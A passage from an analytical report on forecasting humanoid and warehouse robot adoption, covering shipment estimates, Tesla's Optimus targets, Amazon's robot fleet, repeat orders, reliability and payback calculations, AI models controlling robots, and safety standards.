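| Entertainment, performance, data production and research | over 60% | over 13,000 |
| Reception and guidance | about 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
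| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

IDC's figures are similar. Research and education, performances, and government data-collection centers accounted for 69% of its total, down from 83.8% in 2025. Schools for younger students, both vocational and ordinary, are also buying robots that once went mainly to universities.

Smart Analytics Global seems to contradict both, because it puts "industrial and commercial applications" at more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50%. It probably defines its categories differently. Manufacturing, warehousing, reception and guidance make up only 37% of Counterpoint's total. Some robots that Counterpoint files under entertainment, data production or research could also count as commercial, such as dancing robots rented out for events. To get above 70%, Smart Analytics Global must be including enough robots from those three categories to make up at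 least a third of all shipments.

Estimates for factories alone differ just as much. HSBC analyst Helen Fang thinks factories account for about half of Chinese demand in 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies. Fang based this on visits to suppliers, who may know more about customers' stated plans for the robots than about how the robots are eventually used.

Demand for robots to produce data is unusual because the robots' work has little value except for training AI models. If the training succeeds, these early purchases will have helped produce useful robots, but if it fails, the purchases will probably stop. Governments pay for many of the data-production centers, so the purchases can continue for a while even if no customer finds the robots useful.

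Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the year's total to more than 38,000, according to 东方财富网's *今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Third-quarter shipments were about 45% higher than the quarterly average for the first half, and most of the increase came from parks, shops and public venues. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) also identifies these settings as the main source of growth.

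AgiBot's recent customers fit this pattern. More than 300 of its robots began performing and leading educational tours at a theme park in Hengqin, in southern China, on September 24. Another 100 work as shopping guides at the British supermarket chain ASDA, where Gasgoo says the model works more than ten hours a day. These could become productive deployments, but a robot can guide shoppers without picking anything up, so success in this job is weak evidence that it could stock shelves.

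Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecasts that cumulative installations will pass 100,000 by 2027, and that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72% of installations in 2027. The total looks easy to reach. If installations in 2026 exceed 50,000, as Counterpoint expects, 2025 and 2026 together will have contributed at least 66,000. The 72% share looks much harder to reach because it depends on a sudden change in who buys the robots. Manufacturing and warehousing took only 18% of installations in the first half of 2026.

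### How many are working

The best-known estimate of working humanoids comes from Alex Zhou, founder of LinkerBot, a Chinese company that makes robot hands. According to Nexithon Technologies, Zhou estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 and told Bloomberg in October 2026 that the number working was in the low thousands. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

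This is one supplier's estimate, and its total is higher than Omdia's (over 13,000, according to Fortune (2026)), Counterpoint's (16,000) and IDC's (about 18,000). But IDC's data roughly support the lower number. If 83.8% of its 18,000 robots went to research, education, performances and government data centers, about 2,900 went everywhere else. Some of those were probably in trials, so the number in productive deployment could be well below that.

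The same calculation for the first half of 2026 gives about 7,700 robots outside those uses, more than twice as many as in the whole of 2025. This is probably the most encouraging figure in the shipment data, but it includes shop guides, home robots and factory trials, and owners may have stopped using some of the robots.

### When shipments lead to lasting use

Shipments have grown much faster than forecasters expected. In July 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* also predicted 38,000 shipments in 2030. By Counterpoint's count, the industry reached that number in the first nine months of 2026. American forecasts of factory robots in the 1980s, by contrast, were all too high. But those forecasts were for robots in use, while Omdia's was for shipments, and Omdia could have underestimated shipments without underestimating how much useful work the robots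 would do.

Pepper, an earlier humanoid, shows that early sales do not always mean lasting demand. The Japanese company SoftBank put this wheeled robot on general sale in 2015 and sold thousands, many of them to shops, banks and other businesses that wanted a machine to greet and entertain customers. SoftBank stopped making Pepper in 2020 because demand was weak, so a forecast that extended the early sales would have been too high. Reception and entertainment are also behind the growth of late 2026, so that demand may not last either, though today's robots move and converse far better than Pepper did.

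Shipments of industrial robots to China led to lasting use, and the country's factories still install more of them than the rest of the world combined. Government support may have encouraged some of the early purchases, but factories are very unlikely to have kept buying for 20 years if the robots had stood idle. The robots also did jobs, such as welding, whose results factory managers could measure. A venue that buys a humanoid to attract visitors may stop using it once visitors lose interest. Renewals at parks and shops over the next two or three years should show whether humanoid shipments are also leading to lasting use.

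### Tesla's targets

Tesla's forecasts for its humanoid, Optimus, have far exceeded its production. In July 2024 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said Tesla would have useful humanoids in low production for its own use in 2025 and, he hoped, in high production for other companies in 2026. In January 2025 he told investors that Tesla planned to build roughly 10,000 that year. He thought it would probably miss that number but would build several thousand.

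| Year | Target | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | About 10,000 planned, several thousand expected | 150–500 according to Omdia, almost 800 according to Counterpoint |
| 2026 | High production for other companies | Early production under way by October, with no customer shipments until 2027 |
| 2027 | First customer shipments | Not yet due |

Even Counterpoint's figure for 2025 is only 8% of the plan. The new date for customers comes from *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026), which reports on Tesla's earnings call of October 21, 2026. Musk said that Tesla had started early production at Fremont and installed the "vast majority" of a line that could make a million robots a year. He expected reaching that rate to take a year, maybe longer. The first customers would use the robots for industrial work.

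A million humanoids a year is about 20 times the global shipments Counterpoint expects in 2026. Tesla's record suggests adding at least a year to its target dates and dividing its early volume targets by ten or more, although two missed targets are too few to establish a reliable adjustment. Large car companies know how to increase production once a design is settled, so targets for later years may need a smaller adjustment.

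### What factory capacity shows

Other companies besides Tesla are building capacity for much higher sales. *中国ヒューマノイドロボット産業の最新動向* (鈴木, 2026), a report for Japan's Aichi Prefecture, describes Chinese plants opening in 2026 that can each make about 10,000 humanoids a year. Agility's Oregon plant is also designed to make up to 10,000 a year, though the company has barely begun making its latest model.

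According to 廖, UBTECH could make more than 6,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2025. It delivered about 1,000 in the first half of 2026, a third of what it could have made in that time. The company has since raised its 2026 target for the Walker S series, which it has been testing in car plants, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. To meet that target, it would have to ship about 4,000 in the second half of the year, more than it could make in six months at its end-of-2025 capacity.

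Capacity figures also depend on how many hours a factory runs. Leju has opened a line that can make 10,000 humanoids a year and finishes one every 30 minutes, according to 杭. Making 10,000 would take 5,000 hours, or nearly 14 hours every day of the year. With one eight-hour shift, five days a week, the line would make about 4,200 a year. On that schedule, it could make the 650 humanoids that Leju shipped in the first half of 2026 in about eight weeks. Leju said in August that it had just signed an international order for more than 10,000 robots, which would keep the line busy for a year or more if the customer takes them all.

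Production capacity is most useful as an upper limit on shipments. A company is unlikely to ship more robots next year than its existing and planned lines can make, so a forecast that requires more is probably wrong. If the robots turn out to be worth buying, spare capacity means that a shortage of assembly lines will not hold adoption back, though a shortage of motors, gears or hands still could. Spare capacity is not evidence of demand, because companies have to build their lines before they know how many robots they will sell.

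## Warehouse robot fleets and repeat orders

In March 2012, Amazon agreed to buy Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts maker of warehouse robots. Amazon has since used almost all of its robots in its own buildings, so it has never had to guess how many it could sell. It now has more than a million. No other recent wave of robots has succeeded so clearly, but these robots are not general-purpose. Most of them only move goods across floors that Amazon designs around them.

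### Bringing shelves to workers

In a traditional warehouse, workers walk the aisles to collect the items in each order. They spend 70% of their time searching and walking, according to *Efficient order picking methods in robotic mobile fulfillment systems* (2019). Kiva's robots bring the goods to the workers instead. *RAWSim-O* (2017), a paper on software that simulates these warehouses, describes the system. The goods sit on movable shelves called pods. A low robot drives under a pod, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where a person takes out the item. The robot then carries the pod to another station or back to storage.

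If searching and walking take up a share w of a worker's time, eliminating them can multiply the worker's output by at most:

1 / (1 − w)

If workers spend 70% of their time searching and walking (w = 0.7), eliminating all of it would multiply output by about 3.3. Kiva's founders wrote in 2008 that their system, whose robots can lift only shelves, at least doubled output. Eliminating about 70% of the searching and walking would be enough to double it.

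The robots' task is easy because the warehouse is set up so that they rarely encounter anything unfamiliar. BTW Media's *Amazon robotics at one million machines* explains that floor markers show each robot where it is, central software directs its route, and people normally stay out of the robots' work area.

The restricted floor also has drawbacks. When a product falls or a robot breaks down, staff may have to close off a much larger area before they can enter safely, which blocks the other robots. A customer also has to install the pods, markers and stations before the first robot is useful. *Order allocation, rack allocation and rack sequencing for pickers* (2019) dates these systems to 1987, 25 years before Amazon bought Kiva.

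### A million robots

Amazon has reported the size of its fleet irregularly:

| Date | Robots |
| --- | --- |
| October 2013 | about 1,400 |
| End of 2014 | 15,000 |
| End of 2016 | 45,000 |
| Mid-2019 | over 200,000 |
| Mid-2022 | over 520,000 |
| October 2023 | over 750,000 |
| June 2025 | 1 million |

The last figure comes from a company statement in Field Technologies Online's *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025). Amazon said the robots were in more than 300 facilities and that it had "deployed" its millionth, a count that could include robots it had since retired. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, removed most of that doubt when he wrote in an April 2026 letter to shareholders that over a million were operating.

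The fleet grew by about 56% a year from the end of 2016 to mid-2022, and by about 24% a year over the next three years. The number of robots added each year still rose, from about 86,000 to 160,000. A logistic curve follows this pattern before it reaches half its ceiling, but the figures are too rough to estimate the ceiling.

News reports in late October 2026, including *Amazon ma już milion robotów* (Łysoń, 2026), still gave Amazon's total as a million robots. If Amazon kept adding about 150,000 a year, it had around 1.2 million by then.

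A robot count is also an imperfect measure of the work the robots do. Amazon says its DeepFleet software, which coordinates the robots' routes, makes their travel 10% more efficient. If the robots did nothing but travel, the same work would need up to 100,000 fewer of them. Better software could therefore slow the growth of the fleet while the robots took on more work. BTW Media notes that the published research on DeepFleet tests how well it predicts the robots' movements, not whether it makes their travel 10% more efficient.

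Robots help with 75% of Amazon's orders, but a person may still pick, check and pack the items. The company had about 1.2 million warehouse workers when it reached a million robots, according to GeekWire's *Amazon’s robot workforce hits 1 million*. A forecaster who in 2012 correctly predicted the million robots could easily have been wrong about how many people would still work alongside them.

### Which signals were right in 2012?

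The best evidence came from Kiva's customers. Kiva opened its first permanent installation in 2006, and within a few years its robots were in use at retailers such as Staples, Walgreens, the online shoe shop Zappos, and Quidsi, which owned Diapers.com. Amazon later bought Zappos and Quidsi, so it could see how the robots performed in its own subsidiaries before it bought Kiva.

Amazon paid about $775 million in cash for Kiva. The price was also informative, because a buyer that spends this much to equip its own warehouses has more at stake than an investor who hopes to sell the shares. Kiva's sales from May to the end of 2012 were $61 million, so Amazon paid about eight times its yearly sales. That multiple is close to Symbotic's when it listed and far below Berkshire Grey's.

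Several other indicators would have misled a forecaster:

- **Profit.** Kiva had an operating loss of $62 million over the same months, slightly more than its sales. As a separate business, it would have looked like a failure.
- **New customers.** Kiva stopped seeking outside business after the purchase. A count of its new customers would have fallen to nothing just before its robots became common.
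- **Publicity.** In December 2013 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, showed a delivery drone on American television and suggested that drones might be delivering packages within four or five years. This drew far more attention than the roughly 1,400 robots Amazon had in its warehouses. Amazon began commercial drone deliveries in the United States only at the end of 2022, when it already had over half a million warehouse robots.

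An earlier large order for warehouse automation had also been a false signal of lasting deployment. In 1999 the online grocer Webvan signed a $1 billion contract for automated warehouses, and two years later it was bankrupt. The warehouses needed more customer orders than Webvan ever received, whereas Amazon already had enough when it bought Kiva.

Even with its own supplier, Amazon took years to equip its buildings. In early 2019 it used Kiva robots in 26 of its roughly 175 fulfillment centers, or 15%. Amazon had stopped selling the robots to other companies, which left an opening for other suppliers, and by early 2019 more than 30 companies supplied similar systems.

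### How late repeat orders arrive

Repeat orders from outside customers are better evidence of demand than Amazon's purchases from its own subsidiary, which are not independent. Outside customers who reorder have seen the robots' costs and failures and could buy something else. The table adds two sets of orders by the logistics company DHL to two cases from earlier sections. One set is for Locus Robotics' wheeled robots, which carry goods for human pickers, and the other is for Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a wheeled arm that unloads boxes from trucks.

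| Customer and supplier | First trial or order | First large repeat order | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DHL and Locus Robotics | 2017 | 2020 (1,000 robots) | 3 |
| DHL and Boston Dynamics | 2022 | 2025 (1,000 robots) | 3 |
| Walmart and Symbotic | 2017 | 2021 (25 distribution centers) | 4 |
| GXO and Agility Robotics | 2023 | 2026 (two more sites) | 3 |

The GXO order is by far the smallest. Three or four years is long enough for a customer to run a trial, get through a couple of busy seasons and agree on a budget. If other humanoids follow the same schedule, a model that enters trials in 2026 will not get a large repeat order until about 2029. The gap might shrink if robots become easier to set up, but customers will still want to see how long the machines last.

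Repeat orders come late in a robot's development, but they can come well before its use peaks. DHL's agreements with Locus grew from 1,000 robots in 2020 to 5,000 in 2023, or about 71% a year. A forecaster who waited for the 2020 order would have missed the first three years but still anticipated most of the growth.

This indicator can also give false alarms, as it did when Bossa Nova expanded at Walmart. The four cases in the table are too few and too well known to show how often wide adoption follows a repeat order. Some of the orders are also weaker evidence than they look. DHL's 2025 agreement with Boston Dynamics was a memorandum of understanding, which usually leaves the customer free to buy fewer robots. Walmart became a shareholder in Symbotic, so it was not a fully independent customer. Locus rents out its robots and supplies extra ones for the holiday season, so a December count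 may be well above the yearly average.

A strong repeat order would be a firm, full-price purchase by a customer with no stake in the supplier, for a different building from the first order. Very few orders for humanoid robots meet even two of these conditions.

### Most warehouses have few robots

The IFR counted about 117,000 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025, not all of them for warehouses. Amazon alone added about 150,000 robots a year between late 2023 and mid-2025, so the IFR's total must leave out most or all of the robots Amazon makes for itself. Anyone who uses that total to measure how fast warehouses are automating could miss more than half of the robots.

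The most widely repeated estimate of how much warehouse automation remains to be done dates from 2016, when DHL's *Robotics in Logistics* estimated that 80% of warehouses had no supporting automation, 15% had equipment such as conveyors, and only 5% were automated. The manual share must have fallen since then. These percentages also count every warehouse equally, whatever its size. Large sites usually automate first, so the share of goods that pass through manual warehouses is probably well below those warehouses' share of buildings.

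Orders for warehouse automation rose by only 7% in 2025, according to an estimate by the research firm Interact Analysis cited by BTW Media. Much of the activity came from a few large projects by retailers such as Amazon and Walmart, and higher steel and labor costs inflated the value of the orders. Many other warehouse owners are evidently still unconvinced that robots would pay for themselves, even for moving goods, which robots have done well for more than a decade.

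### Why picking took longer

With Kiva's system, workers still had to take the right item off the shelf. Every pod has the same base, but the goods on it can be almost anything. *The Box Does Half the Picking*, a blog post about Amazon's robots, divides the problem into four parts. The robot has to handle a very wide variety of products, some of them new that week. The products lean on one another and block one another from view. The robot also has to find a good place to attach its suction cups, and it has only about a second to do all this.

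Amazon ran public contests to encourage research on robotic picking. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 26 teams from the first contest and describes the contest's task as a simplified version of filling orders. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that robots in the second contest had 15 minutes to pick 12 items from a shelf and another 15 to put 12 items onto one. That allowed 75 seconds per item, and the items came from a set of only 39 products. Workers in one of Amazon's warehouses put away an item about every 15 seconds.

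Parcels were the easier place to start because they have more regular shapes and carry a label. Amazon describes Robin, which lifts parcels out of a pile for sorting, as the first arm its robotics division deployed. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on more than 394,000 picks to predict which grasp would work. In one comparison, the model raised the success rate from 95.0% to 96.2%, which cut failures by about a quarter, equivalent to 12,000 fewer per million picks. By 2024 Robin had made three billion picks.

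### What Amazon's newer robots can do

One version of Amazon's Vulcan robot puts individual items into crowded fabric pods, and another takes them out. *Stow* (2025) reports that the first version had made over 500,000 attempts to put items away in a working warehouse, and more than 85% succeeded. In March 2025 it put away 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. Amazon's target was 300 an hour for 80% of items, with the robot working more than 20 hours a day. Failures included crushed boxes and books that folded against neighboring items.

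The version that picks items has to pull them sideways off a shelf, which *Vulcan Pick* explains is harder than lifting them out of a bin. Gravity helps keep the other items in a bin in place, while a robot pulling an item off a shelf must suddenly support the item's weight as it comes free, and often drops it.

The paper gives a success rate of over 90%, but this covers only the picks the robot attempted. BTW Media breaks the figures down for January to March 2025:

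| | Requests | Share of all requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent to the robot | 6,561 | 100% |
| Attempted | 5,157 | 79% |
| Completed | 4,690 | 71% |

So people had to handle more than a quarter of the requests. The workload was also light, at about 16 requests an hour, based on about 12,000 requests over six months and roughly six hours of work per weekday. The trial is good evidence that the robot could do many of the picks, but weak evidence that it could keep up with a person.

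Amazon says Vulcan can handle about three-quarters of the products it sells and can signal for a person's help when it cannot move an item. It works mainly on the highest and lowest shelves, which are the most awkward for people to reach. As of May 2025, Amazon had tested six item-stowing Vulcan robots in Spokane and planned to add 30 more there, followed by a larger deployment in Germany. These numbers are tiny compared with the fleet of robots that carries the shelves.

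Amazon is also trying to make picking easier by changing how it stores goods. Its Sequoia system keeps them in containers, which mobile robots and arms move around the building. An arm called Sparrow moves individual products between containers. Amazon says Sequoia can hold more than 30 million items at its site in Shreveport, Louisiana. It also says Sparrow can handle 200 million products, but that figure does not measure how often the arm succeeds with them.

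In October 2025, Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated robotic arms. Amazon had stopped using it by late February 2026, though it kept the underlying technology, according to an update to the announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). The company had one of the best places in the world to test the robot and still dropped it within about four months, so even a launch by an experienced operator is weak evidence of lasting use.

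### Will specialized machines get there first?

Amazon's experience supports the argument that specialized machines will take most warehouse work before humanoids can do it. Specialized machines already move shelves, sort parcels and unload trucks, and they don't have to balance on two legs. BTW Media cites a New York Times report that Amazon's robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid more than 600,000 US hires by 2033. Amazon said this was one team's view and not its hiring plan. But if specialized machines replace even half that many hires, much less work will be left for humanoids.

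A humanoid still has to identify an item on a crowded shelf and grasp it without disturbing the others, just as Vulcan does. If better AI lets a humanoid do this, the same AI should also improve a fixed arm, which is simpler to build and can run on mains power. Specialized robots are also becoming easier to instruct. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) describes an upgraded mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts. The upgraded robot was still in a laboratory pilot in mid-2026, and use in Europe was planned for the first half of 2027.

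Humanoid makers reply that most warehouses are not like Amazon's. Many are old or rented, with narrow aisles and no room for a robot-only floor. A logistics company may also lose the customer whose goods it stores before new equipment has paid for itself. We can express this as a break-even point. Suppose it costs B to adapt a building for specialized machines, which then do an hour of a worker's job for s dollars, while a humanoid needs no changes to the building but costs h dollars for the same work. If h is greater than s, the specialized machines are cheaper once the hours of work exceed:

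B / (h − s)

If adapting the building costs $2 million and specialized machines save $10 an hour compared with humanoids, the machines break even after 200,000 hours of work. One job on two shifts takes about 4,000 hours a year, so the machines would have to do ten such jobs to break even over five years, or 25 if the company could count on only two years in the building. Humanoids therefore have their best chance at small sites and on short contracts, provided they can do the work.

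A building's age may matter less than humanoid makers suggest, because some specialized machines need few changes to the building. Locus's robots drive along ordinary aisles and meet workers at the shelves, and Stretch unloads trucks at existing loading docks. B is small for these machines, so humanoids have only a small advantage over them. Legs would still be better for stairs and raised platforms, but a wheeled robot with arms could do many of the other jobs.

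Specialized machines can also create work for humanoids. Digit's job of moving totes at GXO exists only because wheeled robots and conveyors already handled the steps before and after it. Warehouses have many gaps like this between machines, and some may be too small to justify a dedicated machine. A humanoid could be worth buying if it covered several of them in one shift, but it would compete with a fixed arm if it did the same transfer all day.

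## Reliability and range of tasks

A humanoid that covers several small jobs in a warehouse is worth buying only if it does each of them reliably. Developers usually report a success rate, the share of attempts that end as intended. Even with a rate above 90%, a robot that repeats a task hundreds of times a day can fail often enough to lose its owner money.

### What failures cost

Suppose a robot makes 60 attempts an hour for eight hours, or 480 in a shift. At 96% success it fails about 19 times, and at 99.9% about once every two shifts. The robot can fix some failures by trying again. Others need an intervention, in which a person has to walk over, pick up what fell and restart the machine:

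interventions per hour = attempts per hour × (1 − success rate) × share of failures the robot cannot fix

If the robot cannot fix any of its failures, it needs 2.4 interventions per hour of running at 96% success and 0.06 at 99.9%.

The robot also stands idle while it waits for help. The table is based on the assumption that a person takes five minutes to fix each failure and the robot does no work during that time. The payback times are for the earlier example of a $100,000 robot with $10,000 of yearly upkeep, working one shift alongside people who cost $50,000 a year and complete all 480 tasks.

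| Success rate | Tasks completed per shift | Failures per shift | Minutes of a person's time | Payback time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 192 | 48 | 240 | never |
| 90% | 288 | 32 | 160 | 30 years |
| 96% | 384 | 16 | 80 | 4.6 years |
| 99% | 453 | 5 | 23 | 2.9 years |
| 99.9% | 477 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 years |

At 96% reliability, a robot that moves as fast as a person takes 4.6 years to pay for itself. That is too long for a buyer who requires a return of 20% or more, even if the robot lasts 12 years. Recovering from failures faster helps about as much as having fewer of them. If a remote operator could fix each problem in one minute, the payback time at the same reliability would fall to 2.9 years.

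Some mistakes waste far more than five minutes of people's time. A dropped part is easy to notice, but a wrong part in the right container may reach an assembly line and hold up dozens of people. Failures also compound when a job has several steps. A robot that gets each of ten steps right 96% of the time completes the whole job only 66% of the time.

Interventions per hour is a more useful indicator than the success rate because it does not count failures the robot can fix itself. A seller can still make the figure look better by running the robot slowly or giving it easy tasks, so a forecaster also needs to know how much work the robot did and how long someone observed it.

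Very high reliability takes a long time to prove. A robot would have to make about 3,000 attempts without a failure, which takes 50 hours at 60 attempts an hour, before we could be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. RL-100, an AI system that learned from human demonstrations and then by trial and error, completed all 1,000 of its test episodes across eight tasks. This rules out an average failure rate above about 0.3%. It also ran a juicing station in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failing, which is nearly a full shift, but it was doing only one narrow job.

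### From images and instructions to movement

Many of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model such as Gemini Robotics 1.5. Such a model learns a task from hundreds of examples in which a person steers the robot. It then performs the task in small movements, processing a new view of the scene after each one. Some developers add a second model for planning. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, an "embodied reasoning" model plans the steps and the vision-language-action model carries them out.

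General-purpose language models, built mainly for text and code, can also control robots by processing camera images and writing code that moves the machine. Anthropic found that such models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. *Robot-Use Agents* adds that slow reasoning and internet connections cause long delays between commands.

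Researchers test how general a model is by keeping certain objects, rooms or tasks out of its training and measuring how far its success rate drops in tests that include them. New tasks are usually the hardest test and the most relevant to a general-purpose robot.

### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

The best recent factory result comes from Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) presents in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids used the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany to move loose metal brackets from a bin into containers in the order needed on the line. They succeeded in 96% of attempts.

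The robots worked autonomously with real parts in a working plant, which is much stronger evidence than a stage demonstration, but this was a proof of concept. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials there were or how fast the line was moving. The number of trials matters because with 48 successes in 50, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to over 99%, while 480 in 500 would narrow that range to about 94% to 97.5%.

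The meaning of the 96% success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. If it is the rate for single brackets, the robots would fill a container of ten without a mistake only two-thirds of the time. If it is the rate for whole containers of ten, they handled 99.6% of the brackets correctly, which is close to what a factory could use. Without knowing the robots' speed and the number of interventions, we cannot tell whether they would have saved labor over a shift.

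Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks in the laboratory, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and measuring liquids with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30–100% from an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20–30% faster. These results are better evidence of the model's range than the brackets are, but a large relative gain can still leave a low success rate. For example, a robot whose success rate doubled from 30% would still fail two times in five.

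### Language models at the controls

General language models have improved at controlling robots even faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how, within two weeks, an OpenAI employee had used the model and a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. By November there were systematic tests of the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

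Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model practiced five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts, each with a different room, lighting and layout. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and the runner-up, Claude Fable 5.2, in 43.

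Results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at four tasks: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, and walking to a goal, at which every other model also always succeeded. These four tasks accounted for 40 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the remaining tasks, which included chess, pouring water and household chores. All the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

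Even the perfect scores are weak evidence of reliability. A robot that succeeds three times in four would get a perfect score in about one of every 18 ten-attempt tests. The rooms were new, but the models had practiced every task, so the test measured how well they adapted to new scenes, not whether they could do new tasks. A simulation also cannot show whether a real robot's motors would overheat during a shift.

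Model rankings also depend on the robot and the tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 78 out of 100 with physical robot arms, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 75. With the simulated humanoid, it scored 53.7, behind Fable's 57.5.

Tests on real two-armed robots show similar progress. The robotics company XDOF gives each model 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each, and people label every failed grasp and collision. GPT-6.2 Astra had an average success rate of 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). With 480 attempts, the gain is too large to be luck. The new model also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. But it still failed more than half the time, which would make a robot useless in almost any paid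 job.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines results from many such tests. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Most of the recent jump came from two language models released eight days apart, while models built specifically for robots stayed on the slower trend. Also, at an 80% success rate, the lowest in the table above, the robot never pays for itself.

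On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model succeeds one time in ten. Counting failed attempts, each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that if the pace since September lasts another year, the model will succeed nine times in ten, at about 3 minutes and $12 per task. At the pace of the past two years, it would succeed about a quarter of the time.

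Even in the faster case, the computing would cost about $240 an hour, roughly nine times what an American warehouse worker costs. The calculation assumes that models improve only by failing less, so cheaper computing would lower the figure. GPT-6.2 Astra's prices are already 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. A language model could also plan the work and leave the movements to a smaller, cheaper model, which would cut the cost and the delays.

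### Hands and batteries

Hands still limit what humanoids can do, though software accounts for some of the difficulty. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for Apollo with many-jointed hands, using the model before Gemini Robotics 2.5. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of attempts at screwing one in, probably because it had to line up the thread first. It tied a trash bag in 44% of attempts and completed a dustpan task in 32%.

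Simple grippers can do more than many engineers expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of difficult household tasks admits he "wildly underestimated" robots with cameras and basic grippers. He had thought that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but the company Physical Intelligence taught its robots to do both from video and demonstrations. Robots beat the test within months. Progress on humanoids may therefore depend less on better hands than their current failures suggest, at least for jobs that need little force or speed.

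Batteries are a smaller problem for most indoor work. Unitree rates its G1 at about two hours per charge, and Apptronik designed the first Apollo to run for about four hours on a replaceable battery pack. UBTECH's Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes. A robot that did this every four hours would lose about 1% of its working time. One that had to recharge for an hour after every two hours of work would lose a third, which is more than the robot with a 96% success rate loses to failures.

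Heat and wear are harder to assess from short tests. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) notes that continuous operation puts heavy demands on cooling and component life, and that dust and reflections can interfere with a robot's vision. A week of full shifts would reveal much more about these problems than hundreds of two-minute trials.

### Legged robots near people

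Even a reliable humanoid may have to work in a closed-off area, as Digit did at Amazon. Cutting the power makes most factory machines safe, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance and, without it, may fall on someone. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, points out that most robot safety standards assume a machine fixed in place or stable when it stands still.

None of the three relevant standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) fully covers balancing robots in industrial settings. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explains that its standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, its standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and its standard for service robots does not apply in industrial settings.

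The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. Work on it began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. In June 2026 the standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft, which experts revise before national standards bodies vote on a later version. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt the standard in Europe.

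ISO 25785-1 may not be published for some time. The revised standard for service robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), completed that later vote in November 2024 and was still unpublished 17 months later, in April 2026. ISO 25785-1 has yet to reach that stage, and if it then takes as long, it is unlikely to appear before 2028. It will also cover only industrial workplaces, so it won't apply to humanoids working among shoppers.

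Factories are generally allowed to use legged robots without a standard. They can assess the risks themselves and keep people away, but they then have to make the safety case without an agreed test, and the closed-off area takes up floor space. Humanoids on stable wheeled bases avoid the problem of falling. ISO is writing a separate standard for industrial mobile robots that excludes balancing ones. Wheeled humanoids will therefore probably work close to people before legged ones do.

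China wants at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including common methods for grading what the robots can do. These methods would help forecasters, who now have to compare companies' own tests. However, Chinese ministries launched a program in June 2026 to get humanoids into regular use in selected settings by the end of that year, so many robots will probably be at work before the standards are ready. Researchers have also paid less attention to standards than to physical safety, which was the subject of most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025).

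### How long adoption takes to follow

Capability has to come before adoption, since nobody can rely on a robot for work it cannot do. The length of the delay depends on which result one starts counting from:

| Technology | Early result | Later use | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
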